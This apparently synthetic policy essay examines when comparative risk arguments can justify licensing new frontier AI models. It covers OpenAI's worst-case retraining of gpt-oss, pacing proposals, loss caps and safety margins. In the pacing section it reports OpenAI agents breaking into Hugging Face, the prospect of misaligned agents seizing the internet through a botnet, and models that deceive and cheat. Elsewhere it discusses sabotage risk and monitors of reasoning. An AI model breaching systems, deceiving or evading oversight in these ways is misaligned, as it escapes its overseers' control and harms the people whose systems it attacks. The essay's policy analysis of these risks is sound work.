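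A licensing body can track the total added risk across companies, which no single company can do. It could set a limit for all models of a given kind and count each approval against it. The numbers would be rough, but the body would at least notice when a tenth applicant claimed the same small increase in risk as the first nine.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Premise 3 is hardest to meet with open weights, because the developer must assume that someone will remove the refusals and train the model further. OpenAI studied this case before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and published the work as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

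The researchers simulated a skilled attacker by retraining the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges, in which a model breaks into a test system to find hidden text.

They then compared the retrained model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with other companies' open-weight models. It performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its "High" threshold in both fields. It raised the level of biological capability available from open-weight models at most slightly. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to release the model.

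B's developer would need both comparisons, because they support different premises. The comparison with o3 was evidence about absolute danger, since OpenAI had measured o3 against a threshold that did not depend on rivals. The comparison with the open-weight models was evidence about marginal risk under the same release conditions.

The study has limits as a precedent. OpenAI could retrain gpt-oss because the model already existed, whereas B is still a plan. The result also depends on the attack methods of 2025, and people can apply later methods to the same weights for as long as copies exist. A slight increase in biological capability may be acceptable once, but the next open-weight developer can use the new level as its baseline.

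### Release conditions for A and B

A's developer can meet premise 3 by offering A to the same kinds of customers as R, with the same tools, monitoring and weight protection. The reviewer should still test whether these measures work as well on the new model. Meta's illustrative standard for biological refusals requires a model to respond safely in at least 80% of ordinary test cases and 40% of cases under typical adversarial attack. A model could meet that standard and still respond unsafely in up to 60% of the adversarial cases, so R's own results would be a better standard for A if they are higher.

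Identical safeguards can also become weaker as use grows. Suppose R's developer has enough staff to investigate 5,000 suspicious conversations a day, and R produces that many. If A produces another 5,000 and the developer hires nobody, half of the suspicious conversations will go uninvestigated. A's developer should show that its monitoring covers both models together, and that a customer banned from R cannot open an account for A.

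The developer could strengthen premise 4 considerably by retiring R when it releases A, or by capping the combined use of the two. If it wants to keep both without a cap, it must estimate how many users and running copies A will add. For misuse, the argument is fairly strong as long as A refuses what R refuses and has no skill that complements R's. For accidents, a cheap and popular A could add real risk even if it is slightly safer than R per user.

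B fails premise 3 because its developer plans to release the weights openly, and nobody can recall open weights. If someone discovered a new danger, R's developer could add a filter within hours, while B's developer could correct only its own copy.

This also undermines premise 4 for B, even if B and R have identical scores. An attacker whose requests R refuses can download B and retrain it. R is also a temporary baseline, because a regulator could order its withdrawal next year, while B would remain available. Later applicants could then cite B as a permanent baseline without safeguards.

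B's developer would have a better argument if an open-weight model as capable as R were already in wide use by January 2027. Attackers could get much the same help without B if they knew of the other model and could run it. The developer would still have to retrain B as an attacker might, test it in combination with other models, and estimate how many more people would use it. Even if this work showed that B added little risk, the reviewer would have to ask whether anyone had found the existing model's risk acceptable. If nobody had, B would duplicate an unexamined risk, and the licensing body should require a full assessment before the weights leave the developer's control.

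## When the applicant already leads

C's developer wants to build the most capable model in the world. It already sells the most capable deployed model and plans to train C with 2 x 10^26 FLOP, four times R's compute. If C's methods are a year newer than R's and efficiency grew sixfold in that year, C will have 24 times R's effective compute. C would then be about 0.53 units above R on the scale that Ho and colleagues used, or roughly a year of frontier progress.

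If the run succeeds, C will exceed every deployed model, so premise 2 of the comparative argument will be false. Better evidence cannot help the developer here, because a more convincing forecast that C will exceed those models also makes it clearer that C has no reference model.

Few applicants are in this position. One supporter of California's SB 1047 expected only a handful of developers, perhaps three, to be unable to claim the bill's limited duty exemption before training.

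This argument is useful for sorting applicants. If 30 companies apply to a licensing body and 27 are clearly behind, the body can assign most of its staff to the other three. But the sorting gives no reason to think those three plans are safe, and they are the most likely to produce a dangerous ability that nobody has seen before. C's developer may still look for a comparison that works.

### The developer's own unreleased model

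A leading company may have an internal model stronger than any on the market. Disclosures from late 2026 suggest that both OpenAI and Anthropic do. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's published losses as showing a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, then a further gap to the company's next internal model. The headline of 机器之心's report on Kaplan's article refers to three generations of very strong internal models at Anthropic. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic has paused general releases until its misuse classifiers improve. If it keeps training during the pause, the gap between its internal and released models will grow.

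C's developer could therefore argue that C will be no more capable than an internal model its staff have used for months without trouble. A reviewer should ask who outside the company has studied that model.

METR has had unusually good access to such models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week assessment at Anthropic by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. The data covered unreleased models, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves. METR was also examining how fast Anthropic's research was moving, which is a different question from whether an unreleased model could help someone make a pathogen.

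Readers of the public version can check even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a fair reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a licensing body would need to see it before accepting the model as a reference.

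The conditions of use differ too. Employees use an internal model on company computers, under whatever monitoring the company has, and outsiders cannot reach it. A good record under those conditions might support training another model of the same strength for internal use, but it would not support releasing one. The company also needed a separate argument for the internal model before training it, when there was no stronger model to compare it with.

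Outsiders could make this comparison more useful by assessing internal models properly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, which he runs, to hosting independent evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. If such evaluators fully assessed an internal model and found its risk acceptable, that model could be a reasonable reference for another internal model.

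### A rival's model

C's developer already has the most capable deployed model, so only a rival's unreleased model could be stronger. There may well be one, since Parekh reports that Amodei believes the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But C's developer knows even less about an unreleased model than B's developer knows about R.

Companies do reveal a little about their progress. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. A rival could learn from those losses that OpenAI is advancing quickly, but not what its next model can do in a laboratory or on a hospital's network.

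The comparison could also become circular. Suppose two leading companies each apply to train a stronger model, and each cites the other's unreleased model as its reference. A body that accepted both arguments would approve both plans even though nobody had found either reference acceptable. With this argument, C's developer could show at most that somebody else may soon reach C's level. That does not make C safer, though it might matter to a government worried about competition.

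### Parity in one dangerous field

C's developer might concede that C will be more capable overall but claim that it will be no better at biology than the developer's current best model. The developer could, for example, leave papers on dangerous pathogens out of the training text. The EU code allows a comparison for a single risk, so this argument could spare C some outside scrutiny for biology, though C would still face full scrutiny for every other risk.

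A generally stronger model can make better use of the same specialist knowledge. Suppose an attack has five steps and the current model completes each one 60% of the time. It completes all five in about 8% of attempts. If C knows no more biology but makes fewer mistakes, completing each step 80% of the time, it succeeds in about 33% of attempts, even though both models might get the same score on a quiz about viruses.

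The claim is even harder to support if Pachocki is right that a model's abilities come mainly from predicting text better in general. A developer that improves C's general ability should then expect gains in fields it did not train C for.

A promise of parity in biology is therefore weak before training, though the developer could test it afterwards with the kind of threat simulation the Frontier Model Forum describes. Parity is least plausible for risks such as automated AI research, which depend on general skill rather than on specialist facts that a developer could remove.

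### Calling the step small

The developer might instead describe C as a modest improvement on a model whose risk is already acceptable. Companies have often improved their models in steady, modest steps, but a step that would have been modest two years ago may now be large.

Bot Mutiny reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on its own capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, six months of work raises the scores as much as nine to seventeen months did earlier. The figure is uncertain. METR gets 1.1 to 2.9 with other methods of analysis, and 1.4 when it includes models from all developers.

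C's training compute would be a poor guide to how large an advance C would be. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. C's developer can use its best model to improve C's training methods, so those methods may get better between the application and the start of training.

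A small drop in loss can also bring a large change in what a model can do. According to Pachocki's figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's losses fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, which OpenAI would reach in about five to six months at the rate METR measured after February 2026. Pachocki admits that he does not know what the new capabilities will be, and that developers may not be testing for them today. C's developer can therefore hardly promise that its next step will be harmless just because it is small.

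There is a better version of this argument. In 2025 Anthropic argued that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models sabotaging people's work or interests was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the company extended this conclusion to future models within a specified scope. C's developer could do the same if its current model were far below a danger threshold and C would stay below it too. But that argument depends on the distance to the threshold and no longer compares C with what others have deployed.

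### Stopping at the reference model's level

C's developer could promise to pause training to test C when it becomes as capable as the developer's best deployed model. If the deployed model used 10^26 FLOP and C's recipe is three times as efficient, C would match it at about 3.3 x 10^25 FLOP, a sixth of the way through its training. With 64,000 of the chips assumed for R, the whole run would take about 90 days, so the pause would come around day 15.

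This attempt helps C the most, because the comparison would be true for the first part of the run. A licensing body could let the developer start on that basis if the deployed model is a suitable reference. The body would have to set the stopping point in advance, add a safety margin and be able to confirm that training had stopped.

Fifteen days into the run, C would not have been through post-training, so comparing it with a finished product would make it look weaker than it is. The developer should take a copy, give it the planned reinforcement learning, and test it with the same tools as the deployed model.

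Suppose the copy is as capable as the deployed model and no worse behaved. The developer has shown that C did not exceed the deployed model in the first sixth of the run, but C will exceed it in the other five-sixths. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post about pacing, doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. Even if that is too pessimistic, the developer should have its argument for resuming ready before the run starts. Otherwise it will have to write the argument while 64,000 chips sit idle, which will put it under heavy pressure to conclude that resuming is safe.

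### How C could qualify without changing

Suppose a licensing body turns down C's comparative argument in January 2027. In April a rival releases a stronger model after a full assessment, and C's developer resubmits the same plan. C would have the same abilities as before, but there might now be a reference model to compare it with.

This is more reasonable than it sounds, because the rival's assessment has produced new information about models of that strength. If the rival had released its model without one, the deployed frontier would have moved just as far, but the reviewer would have learned much less. If the rival's model were closed, C's developer would need the body's help to make the comparison, even after a good assessment.

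The rival, however, had to release its model first, and it could not have justified that release by comparison. If the body accepted only comparative arguments, every new model would have to be at or below the level of the strongest deployed one, so no approval could raise the limit. If the body also required a safety margin, new models would have to stay some way below the limit. And if it withdrew the strongest model after an accident, the limit would fall, and no later approval could raise it again.

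### Whether to freeze the frontier

Some people would welcome such a freeze, or at least a much slower pace. In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it could increasingly help build the next generation of AI. The other was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

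He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can act as agents, deceive and cheat, so researchers can study these problems directly. He thinks even an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Leicht also distinguishes pacing from a pause. Leicht considers it a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position, whereas pacing would let governments speed up or slow down development depending on how well society is coping.

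Amodei wants the law to include capability thresholds. As Parekh explains, the law would block developers from training or deploying models that lacked matching gains in safety and security. C's developer could comply by improving its safeguards, without waiting for a rival to overtake it.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself and notes that Amodei's own company is currently winning the race. The worry would be greater under a rule that accepted only comparisons with deployed systems, because competitors could catch up with the leader but never overtake it by selling a better product. Amodei wants outside enforcement. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes him warning against trusting self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

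### Common limits and an international cap

Pachocki's common limits would freeze the frontier until developers reached a milestone, such as building a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Developers would then set a higher limit.

Kaplan also wants to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems keep building better successors by themselves, but argues that a complete system would have to make up for the weaknesses of loss as a measure.

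Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a simple version in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think this would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing down. One of their concerns is that post-training alone might turn existing models into superhuman AI researchers. Another is that developers could game the limit. For example, an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text. Auditors would spot that trick, but might miss a subtler one.

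They also worry about an "overhang", meaning better training methods that companies discover during the freeze and use all at once when it ends. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, methods would be 36 times as efficient after a two-year freeze. On Ho and colleagues' scale, that equals about 0.60 units, or slightly more than a year of frontier progress in one step. Thieves could also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues answer that an overhang does harm overall only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained.

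A comparison-only rule would have the same problem, because companies could keep using the models they already have to improve their methods. Amodei has proposed a smaller measure, in which companies would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The delay was short because research continued with the previous model, which was only slightly weaker. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

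Others want a longer stop. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argues that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown alone would not be enough.

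Among other agreements, he suggests Plan S, a draft published in 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. All four invented models exceed that limit, and even A would use ten times as much. Because the cap is absolute, A's developer could not avoid it by comparing A to R. But if efficiency kept growing sixfold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match R's effective compute after about 2.2 years. The draft therefore also restricts research. Otherwise, the cap would have to keep falling.

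A licensing body that accepted only comparative arguments would be a poor way to get a freeze, even for people who want one. The limit would be set by the strongest model deployed when the rule took effect, without anyone deciding whether that level was safe or what would justify raising it. A developer outside the body's jurisdiction could also raise the limit for everyone by releasing a stronger model, however carelessly. If governments want a freeze, they should choose the level openly and specify what would end the freeze.

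### What C's developer has to argue instead

If C will exceed the systems already deployed, its developer needs an argument about absolute risk. For each serious danger, the developer has to show either that C won't be capable of causing it or that C's safeguards will contain it.

The first approach works best where current models are far from dangerous. Suppose a model would need to complete 60 of 100 tasks to carry out some kind of attack, the best deployed model completes 10, and each of the last three models gained about 4. Even if C gained three times as much, it would complete only 22. The developer could begin training based on this forecast, then check it at set points during training. A leading developer probably can't use this approach for cybersecurity, since OpenAI has already placed Astra at its "Critical" threshold.

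Where C may be dangerous, the safeguards have to be good enough on their own. Suppose a licensing body will tolerate at most one successful attack in 100 years and expects 20 serious attempts a year. If half of all attempts would succeed with C's unrestricted help, and none would succeed without it, the safeguards can let through at most one attempt in 1,000 (20 x 0.5 x 0.001 = 0.01 a year). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher, testers would need to see the safeguards block about 3,000 independent attempts without letting any through. Real attackers learn from failed attempts, so the test would also need skilled people who keep looking for new methods.

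The developer needs some safeguards before training starts, because a thief could steal the weights or its own staff could misuse them before release. Anthropic, a leading developer, recently waited for this reason. Stanton reports that it delayed its next training run from November to January to improve its weight security and alignment.

Absolute arguments are harder to make than comparisons, and a leader's first attempt may not be good enough. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument about risks from automated AI research, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the case rested on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size and how its questions were worded. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that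 catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but judged that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can therefore find weaknesses in this kind of argument if they see the confidential evidence. C's reviewers would need at least as much access as METR had, and the power to refuse an application. Amodei's proposals would provide both. They include a risk assessment whenever a company begins training a frontier model, mandatory outside testing, and government authority to block internal training as well as release.

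A licensing body should reject the comparative argument for C's full training run. If the developer's best deployed model has an up-to-date assessment, the body could approve training up to that model's capability level, with a margin and an enforceable stop. It should approve the rest only after reviewing an absolute safety argument that includes test results from the stopping point.
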